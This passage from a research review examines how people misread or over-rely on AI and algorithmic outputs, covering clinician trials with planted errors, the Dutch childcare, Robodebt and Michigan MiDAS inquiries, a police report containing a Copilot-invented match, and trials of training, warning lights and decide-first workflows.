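The benefit and harm of using CORA would cancel out for physicians if about 47 percent of its advice were wrong, and for Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians if about 20 percent of the predictions they saw were biased. Task difficulty matters just as much. By the same calculation, the chatbot for benefits advisers in Los Angeles would do net harm on easy questions if more than 18 percent of its suggestions were wrong, but on hard questions only if more than 84 percent were. Advisers already knew most of the easy answers, so correct suggestions could help only a little, while wrong ones could do a lot of harm.

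The sum is only a rough guide. It gives every error equal weight, although a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary scan. It also holds only if people respond the same way however often the tool fails. Clinicians who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one, which would increase the loss from each remaining error.

### Which mistake costs more

When a tool is usually right, clinicians have many more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians kept a wrong answer in 61 decisions where CORA was right, and switched from a right answer to CORA's wrong one in 17. Rejecting good advice therefore led to more than three times as many wrong answers as accepting bad advice, even though physicians made the better choice about 64 percent of the time with both kinds.

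Physicians would have scored 87.5 percent if they had always copied CORA, about 5 points more than they did. If they had switched only when CORA was right, they would have reached 94 percent. Their own judgement could therefore still add 6.5 points, which would be lost under a rule of always following the tool. Wu and colleagues' trial supports the same view, since physicians lost marks by leaving out good recommendations but also contributed some that the AI had missed.

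There are good reasons to doubt that this applies to all of medicine. Wu and colleagues also tested AI systems working alone and found potential for severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the model. Most of the severe errors were omissions. A doctor who accepts every recommendation and assumes the list is complete will repeat them, because nothing on the screen shows whether a plan is complete. All the models also did worse when the researchers changed case details that should not have mattered. But doing nothing had potential for severe harm in 37 percent of cases, so ignoring the AI is not necessarily safer for a doctor who has no specialist to ask.

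The evidence is strongest for written cases where the model is more accurate than the doctor and has the same information. It is weaker at the bedside, where a doctor may reject advice because of information the model did not have.

### Planted errors and real patients

Researchers often plant errors in the AI output because real ones are too rare to study in a small experiment. Half of the AI predictions in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment came from biased models, and 30 percent of the suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' main set were wrong. Such experiments show that AI errors can mislead clinicians, including physicians in Pakistan who had completed a course in AI, but they do not measure how often this happens in practice.

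*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists used a real model that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. They adopted the model's mistake in 12 observations, or 0.2 percent of the total. That is a tenth of the model's wrong outputs, a much lower rate than in the experiments with planted errors.

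Large trials with real patients have also found benefits. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors found a precancerous growth in 55 percent of patients when software pointed out possible growths, and in 40 percent without it.

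These results are far better evidence about patients than results from any written case, but neither trial measured deaths from cancer, and both involved narrow tasks in which a clinician can look directly at what the software has marked.

Clinicians who rely on a tool may perform worse when it isn't available. Sánchez cites a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found precancerous growths 28 percent of the time before their clinics introduced it and 22 percent afterwards. The study was not randomised and compared two periods of only three months each, so a change in patients could also explain the drop.

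## Official inquiries and reported failures

Official inquiries into the best-known failures have mostly blamed policies, managers and missing checks. Frontline workers' misreading of the output usually played a smaller part, or investigators could not establish what those workers thought it meant. The inquiries still provide evidence unavailable from experiments, because investigators can read emails, watch recordings of meetings and question the people involved.

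### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities began using a model to flag childcare benefit applications that might be wrong. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model scored applications by their risk of inaccuracy. A parent can submit an inaccurate application by misjudging next year's income, so a high score did not establish fraud. Officials nonetheless investigated the selected parents, suspended their benefits and could impose heavy fines, according to *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

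A civil servant had to review each flagged case by hand, but Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the authorities gave the reviewer no information about why the score was high. A reviewer who knew that a sudden change in income had raised the score could have asked for payslips, and one who knew that nationality had raised it might have objected. Without this information, a reviewer could easily assume that the system had found something the file did not show.

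Amnesty International's account shows what the authorities failed to tell reviewers, but not what reviewers concluded from the scores. Some may have taken a high score as a sign of fraud, which would be interpretation bias. Others may have known that it was only a reason to look more closely, but still found it hard to clear a parent without knowing what the parent was suspected of. The model also adapted over time and flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch ones. If its scores influenced reviewers' findings and those findings fed back into the model, the reviewers would have helped entrench this disparity.

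The benefit rules caused much of the harm. The Dutch parliament's 2020 inquiry report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), criticised an all-or-nothing approach under which parents who could not account for part of their childcare costs had to repay the whole benefit. It also criticised officials for investigating whole groups of parents because they suspected some of cheating. Explaining the scores to reviewers might have spared some parents an unjustified accusation, but the reviewers would still have had to apply the repayment rule.

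### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a misreading of income data part of policy. Benefit payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the Department of Human Services took annual pay figures from the tax office, divided them evenly across the fortnights and treated the results as the person's actual fortnightly earnings.

To illustrate the error, suppose a woman claims benefits for 13 fortnights while out of work, then earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. She truthfully reported no income while claiming, but the average makes it look as though she hid A$1,000 in each of those fortnights, or A$13,000 in all. Averaging works for people with a steady wage but fails for those who move in and out of work, who are also likely to need benefits.

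Before Robodebt, the department treated this kind of mismatch as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting each recipient and, if necessary, asking employers for exact pay details. Under Robodebt, the department could raise a debt from tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed. The New Daily (2023) reports that the department wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

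The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme examined the scheme from its pilot in April 2015 to November 2019, when the government stopped using averages as the sole basis for debts. It mainly blamed ministers and senior officials. Government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that such averaging did not fit the legislation, and the Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", a phrase Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The scheme was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA, but it continued for almost three more years.

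The Goulburn Post reports that the Commission also found that Stuart Robert, one of the ministers responsible, had publicly defended the accuracy of the debts with statistics "which he knew could not be right". Robert said he had worked hard to get the legal advice and close the scheme.

Some frontline workers understood the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the Commission that she had warned senior managers in 2017 that the department was raising debts people did not owe. Better training in what an average means might have produced more such warnings, but they would not have stopped the debts unless someone with authority acted on them.

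Even with its powers, the Commission struggled to establish what people had believed. It quoted emails and briefs at length because direct evidence of what had happened was scarce, but such documents can be ambiguous. An official who wrote "income" when the figure was an average may have misunderstood the figure, or may have understood it and chosen the more convenient word.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

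From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to determine that people had committed fraud. MiDAS compared what claimants and employers had reported. When the reports differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire and could record a finding of fraud if no answer arrived within ten days. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a US federal appeals court considered claimants' allegations that many questionnaires had gone to online accounts they no longer checked, and that the software had spread a quarter's pay evenly across its weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual pay. Claimants found to have committed fraud faced penalties of up to four times the overpayment.

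The agency later reviewed its decisions from this period. The software had made 40,195 fraud findings on its own, and 85 percent of them were wrong. A person had played some part in another 22,589, and 44 percent of those were wrong. The agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, so the difference in error rates doesn't measure how much human review helped. But the 44 percent error rate is strong evidence that involving a person did not make the process safe.

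In the fully automated cases, no frontline worker read the output, so a worker's misunderstanding cannot explain the harm. These cases still fit Danks and London's original definition, which also covers misreadings by automated systems. One part of MiDAS detected an inconsistency, and another treated it as proof that the claimant had meant to deceive. An employer's typing error could set off the same sequence.

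It is unclear from the error rate whether staff who handled the other cases mistook a mismatch for proof, or knew that it proved little and followed the agency's procedure anyway.

### West Midlands Police and a match that never took place

A more recent case involves AI-generated text. On 16 October 2025, a safety advisory group run by Birmingham City Council decided that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a football match at Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban, largely because of disorder when the club played Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. After public criticism, the group asked for a written report and met again on 24 October to reconsider.

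The police report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham in November 2023, but there was no such match. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, wrote in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that a police interviewee had traced the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot. He listed eight inaccuracies in the police report.

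| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham on 9 November 2023 | The match never took place, and the claim came from Copilot |
| Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said they had deployed 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Somebody, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw one Maccabi supporter into a canal |
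| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official Dutch report mentions one assault on one driver |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Cooke attributed only the West Ham claim to AI. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of the UK parliament, concluded from confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam had also originated in a Copilot query. Other claims did not come from AI. For example, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, admitted that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption".

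The match that Copilot invented appeared eight days after the group first decided to exclude the fans, so it could have affected only the decision to keep the ban. But the police had already written to the group's chair on 10 October with questionable information about Amsterdam, and the committee understood that some of it came from an AI search. Cooke found that the oral briefing on 16 October did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies, but thought the commanders would have had them in mind.

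Maccabi's own decision may also explain the fans' absence from the match. The Joint Audit Committee's *Publication of Statement of Accounts 2025/26 Annual Governance Statements* (2026) records that the club decided on 20 October to refuse any tickets it might receive. That was after the first decision and before the second. The episode also damaged the police's relations with Birmingham's Jewish community, but the parliamentary committee attributed much of this damage to the force's failure to consult local Jewish representatives in time.

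Only weeks earlier, on 17 September, a senior officer had told an ethics panel that the force already had a policy on Copilot but was still analysing its training needs, according to minutes quoted by The JC, a Jewish newspaper. The officer warned that training everybody would probably be very expensive, so the force planned to give the tool only to office-based support staff. Officers on patrol would not have had it under that plan, but people who prepare the documents on which commanders rely still would.

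Neither Cooke nor the committee established what the person who ran the search thought the answer was. If they took it for a record retrieved from a fixture list, they misread generated text, but if they knew that Copilot invents things and did not check, they showed automation bias. The IOPC (2026), the police conduct watchdog, is investigating an allegation that a staff member obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The alleged conduct could equally be explained by carelessness after the search or by a misunderstanding.

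Senior officers, by contrast, did not know that they were reading an AI system's output. Guildford told the committee in December that the West Ham claim came from "social media scraping", and in January that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in a letter six days later. The committee accepted that he had not intended to mislead it, but criticised him for not finding out. Evidence from the force suggested that staff had used Copilot without authorisation and had not told him at first. Training on the weaknesses of chatbots would have been little help to a commander who saw only a sentence in a police report.

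The force's usual checks might have caught the error, but some of the material had bypassed its intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's view of the Maccabi fans. The false claims about Amsterdam fitted that view, so officers may have felt less need to question them. This resembles selective adherence, but the human errors in the table followed the same pattern, which suggests that the bias did not depend on AI.

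### What incident systems record

Reports of harm in healthcare often contain more information about the device than about what its user believed. In *More than algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 safety events involving medical devices with machine learning that had been reported to the US Food and Drug Administration. They classified 93 percent as problems with the device and 7 percent as problems with how people used it, but the problems with use were about four times as likely as the device problems to have harmed a patient.

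The 7 percent figure probably underestimates how often users were at fault. People usually have a reason to report a broken device, but a doctor who misreads a score may never find out. If a nurse takes the absence of a sepsis alert to mean that the patient does not have sepsis, the hospital may record only a delay in treatment. Nobody would discover the misreading later unless the reporting form included questions about what the nurse saw on the screen and how the nurse interpreted it.

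ECRI, a US patient safety organisation that collects incident reports, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first in its list of health technology hazards for 2026. In one of its tests, a chatbot approved placing a return electrode, a pad that carries current out of the body during some kinds of surgery, over a patient's shoulder blade. Following that advice could burn a patient. Staff who treated the reply as a checked clinical instruction would have made much the same mistake as someone who treated Copilot's answer as a fixture list. The test shows that the hazard exists, but it involved no patient, so it can't show how often staff act on such answers.

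General databases of AI incidents have a similar gap. The AI Incident Database's entry on the West Midlands case lists Microsoft as the alleged developer, the police as the deployer, Copilot as the system and the groups harmed, but these details don't show what the person using Copilot believed. The OECD's entry, *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), comes from an automated monitor and attributes the errors to a malfunction of the AI system. That label is reasonable because Copilot did produce a false statement, but a researcher searching for cases of human misreading could miss this one. The entry also gets the order of events wrong by describing the report as leading to the ban.

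Missing training records make it harder to learn from such errors. Avon and Somerset Police, another English force, said that none of its training on generative AI was mandatory and that it did not record how many people had completed it. If a false statement reached a police file there, an investigator could ask the person responsible whether they had been trained, but could not tell whether untrained staff made such mistakes more often than trained ones.

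### Who gets the blame

The account of a failure depends partly on who investigates it. Cooke said his role was to inspect how well the force worked, not to examine the conduct of individuals, and he found faults in its command structure, record keeping and handling of intelligence. The IOPC investigates individuals, and by August 2026 it had told five people, including Guildford, that they were under investigation. It suspected Guildford of failing to ensure proper scrutiny of the briefing, but stressed that the investigations did not mean disciplinary proceedings would follow. The two accounts are compatible, but a manager who read only about the individuals might discipline a researcher without training the next one to use the same tool.

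Similar problems have since led to both organisational measures and an investigation of an individual. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* reports that Alex Murray, who heads a national centre for AI in policing, told forces in England and Wales to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice. The pause treats unreliable text as a risk for the organisation to manage. In October, TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reported that the Independent Office for Police Conduct was investigating a senior detective in Derbyshire for alleged gross misconduct. If the allegation is true, the detective's responsibility will depend partly on what the force had explained and permitted.

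One way to divide the blame is to ask what would have changed if the frontline worker had read the output correctly. In the West Midlands, one person who doubted the invented match could have removed it from the report within minutes. Taylor read Robodebt's averages correctly but could not stop the scheme. Workers deserve more of the blame when they had both the information and the authority to act on it. When they lacked either, the deployer is mainly responsible, along with the maker if it left the output's meaning unclear.

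Heavy workload is harder to assess as a cause. It could explain why a researcher did not check a football result or why a benefits reviewer accepted a score, but it would not excuse an agency that gave staff too little time to review decisions properly. Inquiries rarely collect the data needed for a comparison, such as how many minutes a reviewer had for each file and whether quicker decisions were worse.

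### What case reports leave out

Case reports are best at showing how a failure happened and in what order. Cooke's team compared recordings of meetings with letters and reports, and so could show that the invented match came after the first decision. The IOPC says in its update that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned the decision" to ban the fans, but this is true at most of the decision to keep the ban. Without the dates, readers could easily attribute the whole affair to one false answer from Copilot.

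Official inquiries cannot establish how often staff misread algorithmic tools. Australia wrongly recovered money from 381,000 people, but a single policy produced those debts, so the figure does not measure how many times staff misunderstood a result. Thousands of misreadings in other offices may have gone unrecorded. Inquiries also don't usually examine similar agencies where nothing went wrong, so they cannot show whether those agencies had better training, a better tool or only better luck.

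Public inquiries also tend to follow disasters with many victims, so they over-represent cases where officials trusted a wrong output. Claimants complain when an agency stops their payments on a false suspicion, but nobody does when an official dismisses a correct warning and an overpayment continues. A family may never learn that a hospital's software flagged a relative whom staff then left untreated. A coroner might find the alert, but only if the patient died and someone looked for it.

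Hindsight also distorts how investigators judge these failures. Once they know that a match never took place, the failure to check it looks inexplicable, even though it was one line in a long document. They also seldom hear about errors that staff caught in time. In Nevada, a nurse refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient who had been flagged for sepsis. The case became known because he spoke to a journalist, not because a safety body had investigated.

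## Trials of training and of changes to the display

Practice on realistic cases seems to change how people use a prediction, but few trials have compared trained staff with untrained ones. Fewer still have tested whether people understood an output better afterwards. Changes to the display have had mixed results. Warnings beside a chatbot's advice raised physicians' scores in one trial, while a richer display in another experiment made people follow both right and wrong advice.

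### Practice on child welfare cases

To judge whether someone relies on a tool appropriately, a trainer normally needs to know the right answer to each case. A radiologist's trainer can find out later whether a spot on a scan was cancer. Later events don't give a hotline's trainer the right answer, because a screener who dismisses a report with a score of 18 may have been right about the present danger even if a judge removes the child the following year.

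In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) propose a standard called critical use, which doesn't depend on a single right answer. Critical use is the ability to weigh a prediction against what the human knows beyond the model's data. For example, a child welfare screener uses a score critically by noticing that it relies on the records of a father who is now in jail. Because the standard concerns how people reach a decision, an observer can apply it before anyone knows the child's outcome.

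A randomised online experiment on child maltreatment screening tested whether practice can teach people when to rely on an AI model's predictions. Novices practised making decisions with the predictions at a faster pace than a real hotline allows and with no real family at stake. With practice, they came to disagree with the AI in patterns that resembled those of experienced workers. Their explanations of their decisions showed that they had learned when to rely on the predictions by using the written accounts of each case, which the model did not have access to.

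The design grew out of the fieldwork in Allegheny County, where screeners had invented a game of guessing the score. In their 2022 paper, Kawakami and colleagues recommend listing what a worker should be able to do, such as spot cases in which the model is less reliable, before designing exercises. They sketch two exercises. In one, workers use the tool to decide historical cases and get immediate feedback. In the other, they guess the score and learn how close they were. Since workers can guess a score without knowing what it means, a trainer would also have to ask them how many children with that score are later removed from their homes.

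The result is encouraging, but experienced workers aren't always right. Allegheny's staff compensated much less for scores that were too high than for scores that were too low, and a novice who learned to disagree exactly as they did would pick up the same weakness. The novices in the experiment also had no supervisor counting their overrides. The experiment is better evidence about reliance than about interpretation bias, because a person can disagree with a score for good reasons without knowing what event it predicts.

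### Teaching people where a tool fails

When a task has right answers, a trainer can find the kinds of cases people get wrong with a tool and build lessons around them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated this process in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. In their main task, participants judged whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. The AI was right 78 percent of the time and people working alone 72 percent, but the AI's accuracy varied with the picture. It was right on 90 percent of pictures with more than five traffic lights and on only 62 percent of those with one to four.

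The method starts with records of people doing the task alone and with the AI. A program groups similar pictures and looks for groups in which people would do better by changing how they use the AI. For each group it calculates:

$$\text{Gain} = \text{errors people make now} - \text{errors they would make under the rule}$$

Suppose people looking at 100 pictures of motorways at night usually accept the AI's answer and get 40 wrong, but would get only 25 wrong by ignoring it. A rule to ignore the AI on such pictures has a gain of 15. An LLM then puts the rule into words and refines it with counterexamples. In one illustration, it first described a group as motorways at night in various weather. The program found a similar picture outside the group, a city street full of cars, so the LLM added that the group's roads were uncongested.

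The program turns each rule into a short lesson. The learner judges a picture with the AI's answer on the screen, finds out whether they and the AI were right, and then sees the rule with more pictures of the same kind. The program repeats any lesson the learner got wrong.

These lessons raised accuracy on the traffic lights by 5.2 percent. Everyone in the experiment, including those who had no lessons, first saw a card that listed what the AI used as input, what its output meant, where its training data came from and how often it was right. The lessons therefore improved accuracy among people who already had basic facts that many frontline workers never receive. The experiment can't show how much those facts helped, because everyone received them.

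The lessons had no effect on a second task, multiple-choice questions with answers from GPT-3.5. MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* reports that the researchers attributed this to the one-sentence explanations that came with the answers, which may already have helped people judge when to trust them. Participants who saw recommendations about when to use the AI, but had not had the lessons, did worse and took longer. Mozannar told MIT News that people seemed confused by such recommendations and disliked being told what to do. An agency could have the same problem if it only adds a line such as "disregard the score for this type of claim" to a screen.

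People don't reliably work out the rules for themselves. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, participants had to describe where the AI went wrong, and only half did so accurately. That half performed significantly better than the rest.

Hospitals could use the method for tasks such as reading scans, where later tests settle many cases. It would be hard to use in child welfare or fraud detection, where the agency may never learn the truth about the families or claims it didn't investigate. The participants were paid online workers looking at photographs, and none had a professional's knowledge of the task.

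### Physicians after a 20-hour course

A longer course did not stop physicians from following an LLM's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The course covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

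The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, look things up elsewhere or rely on their own knowledge. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, could see the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group they were marking.

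| Measure | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (CI 8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (CI 10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases that contained them. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among physicians who read a wrong recommendation may have been larger.

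Every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that trained physicians remain susceptible to wrong advice, but not whether the course made them less so. If untrained physicians would have lost 28 points on average from the same errors, the course halved the loss. If they would also have lost 14 points, it gave no protection. If they would have lost only 5, because they seldom opened ChatGPT, the course may have done harm by making physicians more willing to use it. Telling these possibilities apart would require two groups of untrained physicians, one given unaltered recommendations and the other given recommendations with errors.

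The physicians had studied how to evaluate an LLM's output, so automation bias is a more likely explanation than interpretation bias for many of their mistakes. However, the scores can't separate the two.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a companion trial in which researchers trained every physician and randomised only access to the LLM, so the trial did not measure the effect of the course. LUMS, the university in Lahore where Qazi works, reports that 58 physicians took the same amount of training and that those who then used GPT-4o scored 71 percent, against 43 percent for those with conventional online resources. Goh and colleagues' American physicians, most of them with little experience of LLMs, had gained only 2 points from GPT-4. Training may not explain the larger gain in Pakistan, because physicians there without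 the LLM scored far lower than their American counterparts, who scored 74 percent, and so had much more to gain from any good source of advice.

### Training compared with no training

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few recent studies to include an untrained comparison group. At a French school, some pupils aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop on how LLMs produce text and why they make mistakes. They also practised judging answers and improving prompts, but on tasks unlike those in the later test. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 pupils who had not attended the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot.

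Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The pupils were not told that half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed, which usually led to a vague or incomplete answer.

| What pupils did | With the workshop | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a good prompt | 74% | 79% |
| Accepted a poor prompt | 52% | 67% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt | 59% | 28% |

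Pupils who took the workshop rejected poor prompts more often, while the small difference for good prompts could easily be due to chance, so the workshop did more than make them suspicious of everything. They also judged more accurately whether an answer was correct, and their final answers were slightly better. Pupils' ratings of their own understanding of AI did not reliably predict how they behaved, which is another reason to doubt the self-ratings used in many surveys of health workers.

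The school assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed to begin with. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were the less diligent ones, their absence made the workshop look more effective than it was. The workshop also didn't cover checking facts against an outside source, which is what a social worker with a generated summary most needs to do.

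Training may raise overall AI literacy scores without improving every skill. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who did a role-playing exercise about how LLMs learn scored higher on overall AI literacy than a control group (55.2 against 51.4). The biggest differences were in understanding data, concepts and programming. Scores for recognising persuasion by AI were almost the same in both groups, at 5.5 and 5.4. A hospital that judged a course by participants' total scores could therefore miss that they hadn't improved at the skill it was concerned about.

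### Two Brazilian offices

Evidence from public agencies is weaker. Gomes (2026), in *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, describes two offices of Brazil's Federal District government and argues that they had lacked training, not technology. One handles disciplinary cases in the health department, and the other reviews contracts and spending in the department of economic development.

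Staff took a 20-hour course of five classes, which covered how generative AI works, how to write prompts, the main platforms, the risks and the uses in public service. They then worked with free versions of commercial chatbots, which they loaded with the laws relevant to their cases. A person had to review every draft before it left the office.

| Office | Average time per case, year before | Average time per case, year with AI | Cases, year before | Cases, year with AI |
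|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health (2023 and 2024) | 17.9 days | 14.7 days | 1,752 | 1,581 |
| Economic development (2024 and 2025) | 34 days | 17 days | 256 | 336 |

Both offices became faster, but neither had a comparison group. Gomes took charge of each office at about the time it adopted the method, and he reorganised how documents moved through it. Gomes acknowledges that these changes could account for some of the improvement. The health office also handled about 10 percent fewer cases in the second year, which may have shortened the wait by itself. A fall in cases can't explain the other office's results, since its caseload grew by 31 percent.

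The government's training school approved the course on 22 July 2024, more than halfway through the health office's year with AI. Unless staff had learned the method informally before then, the course can't have caused the improvement in the earlier months.

Gomes designed the method, taught the course, managed both offices and signed the report on the health office's results, as the paper discloses. The figures come from the government's case system, so others can check them. But they measure speed, and a caseworker who misreads a chatbot's summary may finish sooner than one who goes back to the file. The health office's report lists no problems related to AI, but it would not include a misreading that nobody noticed.

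The second office adds some evidence, because the method is less likely to have coincided with faster work by chance in two departments than in one. The course was open to staff from the whole Federal District government, so Gomes could have run a fairer test by comparing offices whose staff took it early with similar offices whose staff took it later, and having someone check a sample of documents from each for errors.

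### Accuracy ratings and traffic lights

Other researchers have tried to change what people see when they make a decision. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides such remedies into those that get users to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. A warning light beside a recommendation is an attempt to show reliability, and asking a doctor to decide first is a way to make the doctor weigh the evidence.

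*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a warning. The researchers randomly divided 72 physicians with AI training into two groups. Each physician judged six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. Three of its recommendations again contained serious planted errors. Physicians needed at least 10 hours of training in LLMs to take part, according to *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*, FindATrial's copy of the trial's registration.

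The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and a rating for each case, shown as a percentage and a red, amber or green light. The researchers produced each rating by averaging assessments of the recommendation by three LLMs from different families. Physicians who saw this additional information scored 7.6 points higher than the control group (CI 1.4 to 13.9).

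The benefit is probably real but could be small. This trial and the 2025 trial used different models and different groups of physicians, so comparing the 7.6 points here with the 14 points that physicians lost because of errors in the 2025 trial is a poor guide to how much of the harm warnings undo. Everyone in the treatment group saw both the test score and the traffic light, so we can't tell which of them made the difference.

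The biggest uncertainty is whether the lights would flag mistakes that nobody had planted. When a researcher replaces a sound recommendation with a wrong one, other LLMs may easily detect the error, because an LLM could get the case right. A chatbot's own mistakes are more likely to come from cases that are hard for LLMs in general, such as a rare disease that resembles a common one. Models trained on much of the same text may then agree on the wrong diagnosis, and the light will be green.

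Base rates matter here as much as they do for a sepsis alert. Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so a red light would usually have been justified, but a usable chatbot is wrong much less often. The next table gives invented figures for a light that turns red for 10 percent of correct recommendations.

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Share of wrong ones that turn the light red | Justified red lights | False red lights | Share of red lights that are justified | Wrong recommendations without a red light |
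|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500, as in the trial | 80% | 400 | 50 | 89% | 100 |
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 90 | 47% | 20 |
| 100, where the models share blind spots | 40% | 40 | 90 | 31% | 60 |

In the last row, a physician who took red to mean "wrong" would be mistaken about two times in three, and one who took green to mean "checked" would accept 60 bad recommendations. Staff can therefore misread a traffic light too, and a hospital that installs one has to explain what each colour means there.

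A useful next step would be to run the lights on a large set of recommendations that nobody has altered and count how often each colour is right before testing them with doctors. The trial should report results for right and wrong recommendations separately, because a warning that makes doctors reject everything would improve their scores when half the advice is bad and lower them when nearly all of it is good.

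### Displays with more information

More detail on the screen can make people follow advice more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting AI advice based on more than one kind of data. The advice was correct in 75 percent of trials. With a plain display, participants followed 67.8 percent of the correct advice and overrode 43.8 percent of the incorrect advice. With a more detailed display, they followed 77.4 percent of the correct advice but overrode 35.4 percent of the incorrect advice.

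When those figures are weighted by how often the advice was right, participants responded appropriately about 62 percent of the time with the plain display and 67 percent with the richer one. The richer display raised the total by making participants more compliant with advice that was mostly right. A manager who saw only the totals might mistakenly conclude that it had helped people understand the advice. Following every recommendation would have been appropriate 75 percent of the time.

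With these figures, the richer display becomes the worse choice once more than about 53 percent of the tool's advice is wrong. Few agencies would knowingly use a tool that bad, but one that is accurate overall can be wrong that often for a small group of patients or claimants. The extra detail would then make staff more likely to accept its mistakes about that group. The heatmaps shown to clinicians reading X-rays also added information without making the clinicians much more discerning.

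### Deciding before seeing the output

If clinicians commit to an opinion before they see a tool's output, a wrong output is less likely to sway them. Psychologists use the term anchoring for the pull of whatever information comes first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether their tailored version of GPT-4 helped physicians and whether the order mattered. They randomly assigned 70 US physicians either to see the AI's analysis of a case first or to write down their own diagnoses and next steps before seeing it. In both groups, the AI then compared its analysis with the physician's and commented on where they disagreed.

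Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85 percent, and those who decided first scored 82 percent. The difference could be due to chance, and the trial was large enough to detect only a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI first did better by 8.9 percent (CI 1.1 to 16).

This doesn't settle whether deciding first is worthwhile. The AI alone scored about 90 percent, so moving towards its answer usually helped. Deciding first is meant to protect people when the advice is wrong, and this trial included no planted errors. Among physicians who decided first, the scores for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12, so forming an opinion first didn't stop some of them from switching to a worse answer. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered alone first, and some still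 gave up right answers for the LLM's wrong ones.

In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues also found that the order of work affected the AI's supposedly independent list of diagnoses. When the physician went first, the AI received the physician's answers along with the case, and its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. A physician could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation when the AI was partly repeating the physician's own answers. To avoid this, a hospital would have to withhold the clinician's opinion from the software until the software had produced its list.

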